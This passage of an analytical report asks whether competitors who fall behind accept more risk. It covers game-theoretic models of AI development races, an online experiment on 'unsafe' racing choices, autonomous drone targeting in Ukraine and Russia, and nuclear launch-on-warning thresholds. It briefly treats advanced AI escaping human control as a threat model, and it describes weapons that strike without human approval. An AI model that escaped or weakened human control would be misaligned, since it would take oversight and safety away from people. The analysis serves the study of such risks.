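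A close race is dangerous because the team with the best performance is certain to win. Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ, measured in the same units as safety. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning this way gives the laggard a prize of 1 with probability s − Δ, while conceding gives it 1 − e with probability s. The laggard therefore concedes as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is larger than e.

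With enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows the leader a safety level of 80%. A lead of 0.1 allows only 20%, which means an 80% chance of disaster. The laggard puts pressure on the leader but never wins or deploys a system, so any disaster comes from the leader's system. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, by contrast, a laggard can win by luck with inferior technology, so a gap can be more dangerous than a tie.

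Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the Armstrong model. The chance of winning still depends on the difference in performance, but a parameter m, which they call decisiveness, controls how much that difference matters. With a performance lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 98% of the time if m is 20. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state that gives up a little safety becomes much more likely to win.

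In their model, a laggard can also become more reckless while the race as a whole becomes safer. Suppose both states know each other's capability, losing is as bad as a disaster, and m is 10. If each state chooses its best response to the other, the results are as follows.

| Leader's advantage in capability | Leader's safety level | Laggard's safety level | Leader's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
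|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.28 | 33% | 14% | 70% | 72% |
| 1.11 | 100% | 11% | 90% | 9% |

As the gap widens, the laggard chooses less safety because its safety matters only if it wins, which is becoming less likely. This is the argument's third premise, that a laggard has less to lose. But a wider gap lets the leader be much more careful, and the leader usually wins, so the overall risk falls. A government worried about catastrophe might therefore prefer a large gap to a close race, even though the large gap makes the laggard less safe.

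The two models also differ on whether it is safer for rivals to know how far ahead or behind they are. *Racing to the precipice* reports that more information increases the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this is true only in highly decisive races. When states learn each other's capability, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. In less decisive races, the safety gained when states are far apart outweighs the safety lost when they are close, so it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

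Knowing the true gap between the rivals might have slowed the race for the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein, who had encouraged the American government to look into nuclear weapons, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

### Races in which position matters little

In some models, races become reckless even when no competitor is ahead. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and whichever firm succeeds is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

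Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they all keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not the firm took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method and calls these conditions the "suicide region". Its argument applies to any race with a concentrated prize and a shared risk, including one to deploy autonomous weapons.

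This reasoning resembles gambling from behind, because the firm discounts a danger it would face anyway. But the leader can reason the same way, because the danger here comes from other firms' research rather than from a firm's own poor prospects.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on safety depends on how many firms compete. When only a few do, extra resources can make the race safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. This fits the earlier point that a laggard may be less safe simply because it is poorer.

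Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, had earlier found that competitors become less reckless when there are more of them. The two models describe different dangers. In the 2025 model, each player chooses how much of a dangerous activity to carry out, and everyone is at risk if the activity passes an unknown threshold. In the 2026 model, a firm can speed up only by neglecting safety.

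In Polborn's earlier model, all players end up choosing the same level of activity, even if they value winning differently, and only the most reckless player determines which levels are possible. If that player were a desperate laggard, the leader would match it, so comparing the two would show no difference and could miss the laggard's influence.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three identical AI labs competing to get through a dangerous period of rapid progress. They take 18 months, but would take 69 under a common rule that served their joint interests. Each lab hurries because it wants the commercial prize and bears only part of the risk it creates. Neither reason depends on a lab being behind. When the assumed risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, removing the competition for the prize first eliminates more than nine-tenths of the extra risk from racing,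 compared with the common rule. When the assumed risk is 25%, it eliminates 69%. These figures depend on assumed inputs, including the 18 months.

### When only the leader can cause a disaster

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume that the lagging firm's technology adds no risk of disaster. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research or in the institutions that manage AI, rises at a steady rate g, slower than a firm at full speed. A disaster is possible only when the leading firm's technology is above the threshold, and it becomes more likely the further above the threshold that technology is.

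The laggard in this model often behaves as recklessly as it can, but this does no harm. In the cooperative outcome, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the laggard races at full speed until it catches up. The leader decides whether to keep going or to slow down and let safety research and the laggard catch up. Once the firms are level, they advance together at the same speed as the safety threshold.

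Whether pacing can last depends on how profitable racing is. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. When both firms race, their profits grow faster than when both pace, by (1 − g)(α − β). If the danger of racing, expressed as an equivalent constant rate of disaster, is below this difference, permanent pacing is impossible. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more growth, (1 − g)α. If the danger is above this second threshold, racing regardless of what the other does is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two thresholds, the firms may either pace or race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

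For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and g is ½, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. At a danger of 0.9, a leader with a small advantage slows down if it expects its rival to slow down after catching up. If it expects the rival to race forever, it races immediately, because that earns it 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit, about 1.5% more than the 0.3396 it would earn by slowing down until the two are level.

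Secrecy makes cooperation harder. If firms can hide new systems until release, a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show that mistrust has a similar effect in a related model where stopping is permanent. If each firm thinks its rival is likely enough to be the kind that never stops, both race until a disaster occurs.

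Which model fits depends on the technology. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption suits an AI system that might escape human control, since a less capable system is less able to do so. It is less suited to a weapon that might shoot down an airliner or mistake a flock of birds for missiles, because a lagging country's weapon can do this as easily as a leading country's. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's hostile laggard is therefore more relevant to military automation. Among companies building the most advanced AI, the leader's behaviour may matter more.

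### An experiment with pairs of players

In the models, players calculate their best strategy. Fernández Domingos and Han tested how real people play a simple race. They recruited participants online and paired them as companies competing for "technological supremacy". Every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more than Safe, whatever the opponent did. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

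Playing Unsafe also created a risk of a "setback", which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied could suffer one. Their risk was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. In the 90% version, someone who played Unsafe half the time faced a 45% risk.

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions made by 338 participants from the second round onwards. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected their general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict how often they played Unsafe. Neither prediction held. Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble did not predict how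 often they did so.

The researchers added the 10% version after the first participants did not behave as the original model predicted. In that version, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than in the other two. So participants responded to risk, but not to the difference between a high risk and a very high one.

### Did falling behind make players less safe?

The finding in the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers chose after seeing that their predictions had failed. In their fullest specification, the estimated log-odds of playing Unsafe fell by 0.296 for each step a player was ahead (p = 0.048). A player equally likely to choose Safe or Unsafe when level would then have a 43% chance of choosing Unsafe when one step ahead and a 57% chance when one step behind.

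The estimate depends on the model's specification. Without a control for what the player did in the first round, it falls to −0.238 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113). Simpler specifications, which assume that position has the same effect regardless of the players' last choices, give small positive estimates of 0.106 and 0.065. These would mean that players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but neither is significant at the 5% level.

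The −0.296 also applies only when both players had just chosen Safe. Adding the paper's interaction terms gives the effect in the other situations.

| Moves in the previous round | Change in log-odds of choosing Unsafe, per step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 |
| Player Safe, opponent Unsafe | −0.078 |
| Player Unsafe, opponent Safe | +0.170 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.205 |

After playing Unsafe, people who were ahead were more likely to play it again than people who were behind. The interaction behind this reversal, +0.466, has stronger statistical support than the headline effect (p = 0.011). Participants chose Unsafe 58% of the time overall, so more than half of the decisions probably followed an Unsafe choice, where the reversed pattern applies.

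The experiment did not assign anyone to be ahead or behind. A player gets ahead by choosing Unsafe more often than the opponent, so the players in front tend to be those already inclined to choose it. This could hide a real effect of falling behind, and it may explain why the estimate changes when the analysis accounts for first-round choices. But one early choice is a crude measure of a person's habits, so the control may remove only part of the problem. Fernández Domingos and Han caution against reading these results as causal.

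The opponent's last move was a better predictor. For a player who had just chosen Safe in a level race, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the log-odds of choosing Unsafe by 0.607 (p = 0.002), enough to turn a 50% chance into 65%. The effect was positive in every specification, but in the preregistered model it was about half as large and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). That model accounts for some pairs being less safe overall than others, so part of the apparent reaction may come from pairs in which both players tended to choose Unsafe.

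In the fullest specification, players in a level race were most likely to choose Unsafe after both had just done so, when neither had lost ground. This looks more like retaliation or imitation than an attempt to catch up. That weakens one possible defence of the title, that reacting to an opponent's Unsafe move reflects a fear of falling behind because a player who chooses Safe against Unsafe immediately loses half a step.

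Fernández Domingos and Han's explanatory model points to the same conclusion. It has four types of player: one always plays Safe, one always plays Unsafe, and two copy the opponent's last move but differ in their first move. None responds to who is ahead. The model still reproduces the broad differences between the three risk levels, although the researchers regard the copying strategies as simplifications of behaviour that may also depend on position in the race.

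Even a strong effect of position would be hard to apply to states or companies, because the rules protect losers from setbacks. A player who is certain to lose can choose Unsafe and collect an extra 1.4 points each round without risk. The experiment therefore assumes that a laggard has less to lose, and it cannot show how people behave when a failed gamble leaves them worse off than an ordinary defeat or also harms their rival. Players also lose nothing by staying in the race, so one who is far behind has no reason to give up.

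The title's claim is therefore stronger than the evidence. The experiment shows fairly well that people play less safely after a rival has done so, but it only weakly suggests that being behind matters in some situations. A better test would randomly give one player in each pair a head start, so that being behind no longer depended on how cautiously someone had played.

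## Loosening human control on the battlefield

Players who fell behind in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment risked losing only a small cash prize. In Ukraine, defeat could mean the loss of territory or independence, and both armies have been automating parts of their attacks. The war is a more realistic test of whether weakness leads armies to loosen human control, but its results are harder to interpret because each side lags the other in some respect.

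Ukraine cannot match Russia in soldiers or conventional weapons, even with its society on a wartime footing, according to Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*. Russian officials have admitted to trailing Ukraine in battlefield software by about 1.5 to 2 years, according to Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) in *AI Policies for Defense and Security*. Either army could therefore count as the laggard, depending on which gap matters more.

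### The last stretch of a drone's flight

Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching live video from the drone's camera. The radio link often fails near the target because hills or buildings block it or the enemy jams it. Terminal guidance software can steer the drone over this last stretch. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software tracks its image and steers the drone into it, even without the radio link.

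One Ukrainian module, the TFL-1, takes over steering a drone for the final 400 to 500 metres, according to RBC-Ukraine, which is about 15 seconds of flight at 100 kilometres an hour. The pilot still chooses the target but may be unable to call the drone off if a civilian walks into view. Other software can lock on from further away, now averaging about one kilometre in combat and reaching about two at most, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study based on dozens of interviews. At the same speed, a drone that locks on at two kilometres could fly for more than a minute with nobody able to stop it.

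Terminal guidance has made drones much more effective. CSIS reports, mostly from 2024 data, that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones needed for each success falls from nearly seven to 1.3, which roughly agrees with the study's finding that one or two drones can now do what eight or nine did before.

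These figures need some caution. According to the study, precision is not very high, and Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target, not at an exact point. The TFL-1 hit its target in all of its first ten test launches, but a module that hits three times in four would do the same in about one of every 18 sets of ten launches. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Brigade, whose unit tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly.

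Terminal guidance software, which steers a drone to a target a person chose, could make accidents less likely, because a drone without it may crash anywhere if it loses its signal. The risk rises when the software also decides what to hit.

### Who approves the target

Ukraine uses the Hornet, an American-made drone whose software can detect, track and attack targets by itself. According to a defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026), Ukrainian forces had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months by early September 2026, and most of the strikes involved AI guidance and targeting.

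The source's word "targeting" does not specify who makes the final decision. The Azov corps modified the Hornet drone to fly up to 250 kilometres. In The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer in the corps said the drone can find and hit a vehicle without human involvement. He said the corps still requires an operator to approve each strike because it does not want to rely too much on AI.

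Practice elsewhere is less clear. According to Ukraine's Defence Ministry, operators fly long-range drones to a designated area, where onboard systems take over navigation and targeting (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system*, 2026). The Hornet drone's manufacturer declined to explain its piloting system to reporters, and Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* concludes that AI's exact part in the decision to strike is very hard to establish.

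The table compares two systems in regular use with two reported cases in which the machine chose the target.

| Weapon or mode | What a person decides | What the machine does | Can a person stop it near the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFL-1 on Ukrainian FPV drones | The target | Steers the last 400–500 metres | Not if the link fails |
| Hornet, under Azov's policy | Whether to strike | Navigates, identifies targets and steers the final approach | Yes, while the link works |
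| Ukrainian "Terminator mode", 2024 (unconfirmed) | When to switch it on | Searches, chooses and attacks | No |
| Russian Molniya drone, July 2026 | The general target, such as a petrol station | Chooses the exact target and attacks | No |

### When the machine chooses

On July 6, 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators concluded that AI had guided the drone responsible, the New York Times reporter Kramer wrote in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the drone had a camera but no antenna for contact with an operator, and none of the half-dozen drones in its group was transmitting. The drone contained a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The investigators also said they found code showing which kinds of target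 it had been trained to recognise.

This evidence comes from one side in the war. The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody could control the drone in flight. But a drone can also fly a preset route to fixed coordinates without an antenna, so the claim that it chose its own target depends on the investigators' reading of the code.

The operators had sent the drone to the petrol station, where its software was supposed to pick out propane tanks. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded beside it. A pilot with a video link might have steered around the building or broken off the attack. Still, people had chosen to attack a petrol station in a city, so the machine's error explains only part of what happened.

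A fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainians in what experts believe were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop, according to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). There may have been earlier deaths. The OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) describes another Russian drone that searched for targets without a communications link and had attacked people at markets, but this source is an AI-written summary in an incident database.

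Ukraine may have been the first to let drones kill without human control. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said in June 2026 that ten drones had cut their communications, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Kyiv has not confirmed this. He also has an interest in the story, because he makes drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules.

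Those rules forbid fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Officials were discussing with defence companies whether to loosen them. It is also unclear what counts as fully autonomous, because Ukraine had no formal definition of an autonomous weapon when CSIS studied it. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukrainian forces are testing AI systems that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza adds that nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

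An older claim comes from a United Nations panel of experts, which reported in 2021 that forces allied to the government in Tripoli had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters in Libya the year before. The panel said the drones could attack without a data link, but did not establish that they had chosen targets themselves or killed anyone. The manufacturer said an operator had to approve each attack. Even if the drones did act alone, the case is weak evidence about laggards, because the side using them was pushing its enemy back.

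### What a weaker force gains and gives up

Militaries first adopted much of this automation to resist jamming. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes machine vision as a way for drones to reach their targets after losing contact with the operator. Russia introduced it in 2023 with the Lancet-3 attack drone. Ukrainian forces adopted it on a large scale for short-range FPV drones in 2025 and for longer-range ones in 2026, according to Trench Art.

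A drone that works without a link can also fly on after its operators change their minds. But jamming harms whichever side faces good jammers, whether or not that side is weaker overall. Pilots can also keep control by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio noise cannot affect. Horowitz and colleagues mention these drones, as does the pilot from the 110th Brigade. The cable limits their range, so they suit the front line better than a road 200 kilometres behind it.

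Jamming may also matter less than many accounts imply. The Azov officer estimated that it makes up about 10% of Russia's effort against drones, which also includes nets, interceptors and soldiers with shotguns posted along important roads. Jamming's share may be small because Ukrainian drones already resist it, so Russia relies on other methods. Azov also keeps many of its drones connected through satellite links such as Starlink, which makes it easier to keep an operator in charge.

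Needing fewer skilled people is a clearer advantage for a weaker army. Drone operators once needed many hours of flight training, but CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use a drone with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. Ukrainian officials told CSIS that they want machines to replace soldiers in direct combat because Russia has so many more troops. The study calls this an "existential necessity" for Ukraine's armed forces.

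An army can keep its soldiers out of danger without loosening human control. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. It was the first fully unmanned operation of the war, but people steered every machine remotely, so it still required many operators. To use fewer operators, an army has to let one person handle several machines, which leaves less time to think about each strike.

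Using more drones at once also leaves operators less attention for each strike. The Azov officer said that AI lets his unit launch several drones together and coordinate them, for example by having one watch a target while another hits it. If operators approve strikes one after another from images the software has already labelled, they may stop looking for mistakes. This tendency, called automation bias, contributed to the Patriot shootings of 2003.

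Having more drones also helps the stronger side. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that Ukraine built about four million robotic and autonomous systems in 2025, but Russia also attacked Zaporizhzhia with repeated waves of drones. Cheap autonomy probably favors whichever side can build more drones, which need not be the side with fewer soldiers.

Machines can also make mistakes that a person would notice. In 2026 Russian forces began painting white stripes and swirls on their lorries, apparently to confuse Ukraine's recognition software. A person would still recognise a striped lorry, but software trained on plain green ones might not. CSIS reports that AI can see through some camouflage that deceives the human eye, if developers keep retraining it on new images from the battlefield. An army that cannot collect those images, or cannot quickly update its software, loses more by removing the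 operator. A side that lags in AI therefore has a reason for caution, even though it might gain the most if the software worked.

### The argument from machine speed

Militaries also want machines to react faster than people can. The argument is that an army whose weapons wait for human approval will lose to one whose weapons don't, so each side has to stop requiring approval even if it would rather keep it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* traces the phrase "machine speed" to former U.S. Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work and describes the aim as acting before an opponent can finish making a decision.

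The argument is strongest for defence against many attackers. Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs people only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal. If one operator took five seconds to approve each interception, approving all 64 would take more than five minutes, and in that time an attacking drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour would cover 16 kilometres. The army could assign more operators, or it could have one person approve the whole group at once and watch for mistakes, which would move that person from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

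A weaker side may automate first if it faces more incoming drones than its crews can handle. But an army that is ahead has the same reason to automate once its rival does, because its speed matters relative to the rival's. Small Wars Journal warns that each side's swarms could push the other to automate its defences, until software escalates a fight the way trading programs can crash a stock market. Leaders and laggards would then have similarly loose human control.

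Most of the strikes described so far did not require decisions faster than a human could make. An operator has time to approve an attack on a lorry far behind the front, and the propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia were stationary. The need for speed therefore explains little of the autonomy in Ukraine's attack drones, though it may explain more of the autonomy in air defence.

People may also contribute little if they have only seconds to decide. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that time pressure makes people rely on quick intuition instead of slower reasoning. A commander could require a person to approve every shot and still get very little judgment from that person.

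### Strong states that have loosened control

The United States has the world's most powerful military, but its leaders have also been pushing for faster automation. In January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued a memo on speeding up military AI. According to Hiebert in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, the memo called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" and for AI agents to help with everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", which means carrying out the steps from finding a target to striking it.

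Targeting can become faster without removing the person who approves a strike. Small Wars Journal explains that in current American plans, a person still decides whether to attack. But the Pentagon's 2023 directive does not ban autonomous weapons or define the "appropriate" human judgment it requires, so commanders could delegate much more to machines without violating it. President Trump's order to rewrite the directive may allow even more delegation.

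Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested how far a supplier could limit military use of its AI. The company refused to license its models for mass domestic surveillance, or for fully autonomous lethal weapons until the models could avoid misfiring on civilians and friendly soldiers. On February 27, 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred it from doing business with military contractors. According to press reports that Hiebert cites, within hours American forces were using Anthropic's Claude model in operations against Iran, including to plan strikes.

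The Pentagon made a replacement deal with OpenAI the same day. OpenAI's national security chief said the company would provide its models only through the cloud, so the military could not build them into weapons. The dispute is therefore good evidence that a leading state resisted a safety limit, but it does not show that the Pentagon had an autonomous weapon ready to use.

American officials may nonetheless see themselves as laggards. Grantland and colleagues find that both the Biden and Trump administrations stressed China's advances and the need to "catch up". The United States is behind in cheap drones. The Pentagon had ordered 22,320 through its main programme by mid-2026 and received fewer than 3,000, while Ukraine was building millions a year. But Hegseth's promise of "maximum lethality, not tepid legality" sounds more like a view of how to fight than a complaint about weakness. If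 every leading state that worries about a rival counts as a laggard, no case could contradict the theory.

Israel loosened control against a much weaker enemy. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told him they often spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked.

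The Israeli military disputed this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers' account is right, people kept formal authority but did little checking. The motive would have been to produce targets faster than human analysts could, not to avoid losing to a stronger army. The shock of Hamas's attack in October 2023 may also have made Israeli leaders accept more risk, as prospect theory would predict, but suffering a recent loss is different from being behind a rival.

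Richer countries at peace are testing similar weapons. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, describes a Swedish drone that selected and bombed a target within an area that a person had marked on a map. This is more cautious than sending an uncontrollable drone into a city, but Sweden wanted a drone that could choose its own target even though it was not losing a war.

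### Autocracy and distrust of soldiers

China offers some evidence that autocrats automate because they distrust their own soldiers. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests issued since 2022. They found prototypes of AI for piloting uncrewed vehicles and for identifying and striking targets on land, at sea and in space. According to Hiebert, the researchers suggest that China's leaders want such systems partly because they increasingly distrust their officers. President Xi Jinping has removed more than half of the military's top officers since 2022.

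The timing fits this explanation, but the procurement requests are better evidence of what the military wants than of why it wants it. China has other reasons to automate, including its rivalry with the United States, which restricts Chinese access to advanced chips. Prototypes also don't show that the weapons are in service, and according to a Brookings Institution report cited by Grantland and colleagues, outsiders cannot confidently assess how far China has fielded more autonomous weapons.

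Diplomats from Russia, another autocracy, have been frank about human control. One told a United Nations debate in 2023 that human control was a priority for many countries, but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". This fits a regime that cares little about keeping people in charge, but a democracy that wanted to keep its military options open might take the same position and state it less bluntly.

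Distrust of soldiers is a poor explanation for the Zaporizhzhia drone. A soldier still had to choose the petrol station, program the route and launch the drone, and could have refused at any of those points. The software replaced only the pilot who would have guided the last part of the flight. This would do little for a ruler worried about disobedience but would greatly help an army worried about jamming or short of skilled pilots.

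Ukraine is the more useful case because it is a democracy that was losing ground. Its government pursued automation as eagerly as any autocracy, so distrust of soldiers cannot be the main reason states automate. Regime type may matter more for the limits states place on automation. Ukraine kept a rule against autonomous targeting of people, and an American company could refuse a military contract on principle and argue about it in public. But the American government punished the company, and democratic Israel apparently allowed very brief human checks, so democracy does not guarantee tight control.

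### Lag or battlefield need

Ukraine's position changed during the war while its government stayed much the same, which allows a rough comparison over time. Russian forces advanced throughout 2025, and many analysts doubted that Ukraine could keep fighting. In February 2026 Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days, and it kept gaining ground that spring. If being behind were the main reason for loosening human control, Ukraine should have loosened it most in 2025 and become more careful as its position improved.

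AI guidance spread furthest in 2026, while Ukraine was advancing, which is the opposite of what we would expect if armies automated because they were losing. Ukraine apparently kept its limit on autonomous killing through its worst period, apart from one reported test in 2024, and officials were discussing whether to relax the limit once the recovery had begun. This favours a simpler explanation, that armies use automation more as it becomes cheaper and works better. The evidence is imperfect because Ukraine was still short of soldiers in 2026 and because the drones helped to improve its position.

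Comparing the two sides is less conclusive. Russia's forces apparently sent a drone that nobody could stop into a city. This counts against the claim that laggards adopt riskier automation if the measure is overall strength, since Russia has more soldiers and weapons, but supports it if the measure is drone software, where Russia lags. An army with less capable pilots might well accept a cruder machine, but no public evidence shows that Russian commanders reasoned this way.

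Russia would have more reason than Ukraine to tolerate errors even if the two armies were equally strong. A Ukrainian drone that goes astray over Crimea or occupied Donetsk may kill people whom Ukraine considers its own citizens, whereas stray Russian drones over Zaporizhzhia kill Ukrainians. Ukraine also depends on Western governments that could withdraw support after a scandal.

Battlefield need therefore explains more than lag does. Jamming best explains the use of software that steers and navigates, because both sides adopted it to solve the same problem. Ukraine's shortage of soldiers does result from being behind, and it helps explain why the country wants to automate so widely, but it mostly affects how much work machines do. Lag explains much less about which countries let a machine choose whom to kill, because Russia, Ukraine and Sweden have all experimented with letting machines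 choose targets, and Israel reportedly reduced human approval to a formality.

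## Nuclear postures set to fire quickly

No government could undo a mistaken nuclear launch, so even a state that accepts risks elsewhere, such as drones hitting the wrong target, has a strong reason to keep people in control of its nuclear weapons. But a state that fears losing its arsenal to a first strike also has a reason to launch quickly, and it may fire on evidence that a more secure state would stop to check.

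### How sure a government has to be

Suppose a warning system reports incoming missiles, and the government has minutes to decide whether to fire its own. Let p be the probability that the attack is real. If the government fires on a false alarm, it starts a nuclear war by mistake and suffers a loss of C. If it waits and the attack is real, it can retaliate only with the share s of its force that survives. Retaliating with the whole force is worth B to the government, so it would lose B(1 − s) by waiting.

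Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and waiting has an expected cost of pB(1 − s). The calculation leaves out the damage from the attack itself, because firing cannot stop missiles already in flight. The government does better by launching on the warning if

p > C / (C + B(1 − s)).

If a mistaken war (C) is as bad for a government as losing its ability to retaliate (B), and it expects 90% of its force to survive an attack, it has reason to fire only if it is more than 91% sure the attack is real. That threshold falls to 53% if it expects only 10% to survive. The table also includes a government that considers a mistaken war ten times as bad as losing its ability to retaliate, and one that considers losing that ability four times as bad as a mistaken war.

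| Share of force expected to survive | Threshold if C = 10B | Threshold if C = B | Threshold if C = B/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 91% | 71% |
| 50% | 95% | 67% | 33% |
| 10% | 92% | 53% | 22% |

Vulnerability hardly matters to the government in the first column, which would want to be more than 90% sure even if it expected to lose everything, but it matters a great deal to the government in the last column. So two equally vulnerable states could adopt very different postures.

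The probability p also depends on how likely leaders thought an attack was before the alarm. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any given day. On a quiet day, when leaders put the chance of attack at one in a million, an alarm raises it only to about one in 10,000. In a crisis, when they put it at 2%, the same alarm raises it to 67%. At that probability, if C equals B, the government that expects to keep 90% of its force still waits, and the one that expects to keep 10% fires.

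The formula assumes that each surviving weapon adds equally to the value of retaliating, but some governments may think that one or two are enough. For example, a state might have 50 mobile missile launchers and face an attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The state can expect to keep only 5% of its launchers, which puts its threshold at 51% if C equals B. But it has a 92% chance of keeping at least one. If one is enough, it should wait unless it is 93% sure.

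### Finding hidden missiles and submarines

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how a rival with better AI could make a state's nuclear force less likely to survive an attack. Drones could watch for mobile launchers over long periods, while algorithms combined the drones' images with other intelligence quickly enough to follow the launchers almost in real time. At sea, sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines on their way to patrol. The U.S. Office of Naval Research has already tried to build systems that track better than people do.

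Horowitz doubts that this would be enough for a successful first strike. An attacker would have to track every launcher at once, possibly across a large country, and pass the locations to its own weapons. The launchers would keep moving while those weapons were on their way. Underwater drones have little room for batteries and cannot easily communicate through water. Covering even the known passages would take very many sensors. These obstacles come mostly from physics and engineering, so better software alone would not remove them.

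But the formula depends on what the threatened government believes, and a state behind in AI is poorly placed to judge whether a rival's claims about tracking submarines are true. It could lower its threshold because of a capability the rival does not have.

### The claim, and why armed forces might resist

Horowitz and colleagues argued in 2019 that states with insecure arsenals would accept more risk from automation. Such a state might automate its early warning to respond faster, keep uncrewed nuclear aircraft or submarines on long patrols, let weapons choose some of their targets, or make its launch procedures more automatic. Horowitz repeated the general claim in 2026 but gave more weight to the objection that armed forces want weapons that work and that they fully control, especially weapons of mass destruction. An algorithm for detecting nuclear attacks would also have to learn from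 simulations, because there have been almost no real attacks. Horowitz therefore thinks that even a military that feared a strike that would kill its leaders or cut them off from their forces (decapitation) would probably not fully automate early warning.

An insecure state can also shorten its reaction time without automating, for example by keeping missiles fuelled and crews on alert. Automation does not always shorten reaction time. If a machine guarantees that surviving missiles will fire, leaders do not need to launch quickly. The cases below differ in whether they involve automation and whether they shorten reaction time.

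| Case | What the state lagged in | What it automated | Effect on reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Perimeter system | Warning time and the survival of its forces and leaders | Most of the transmission of a launch order | Gave leaders a reason to wait |
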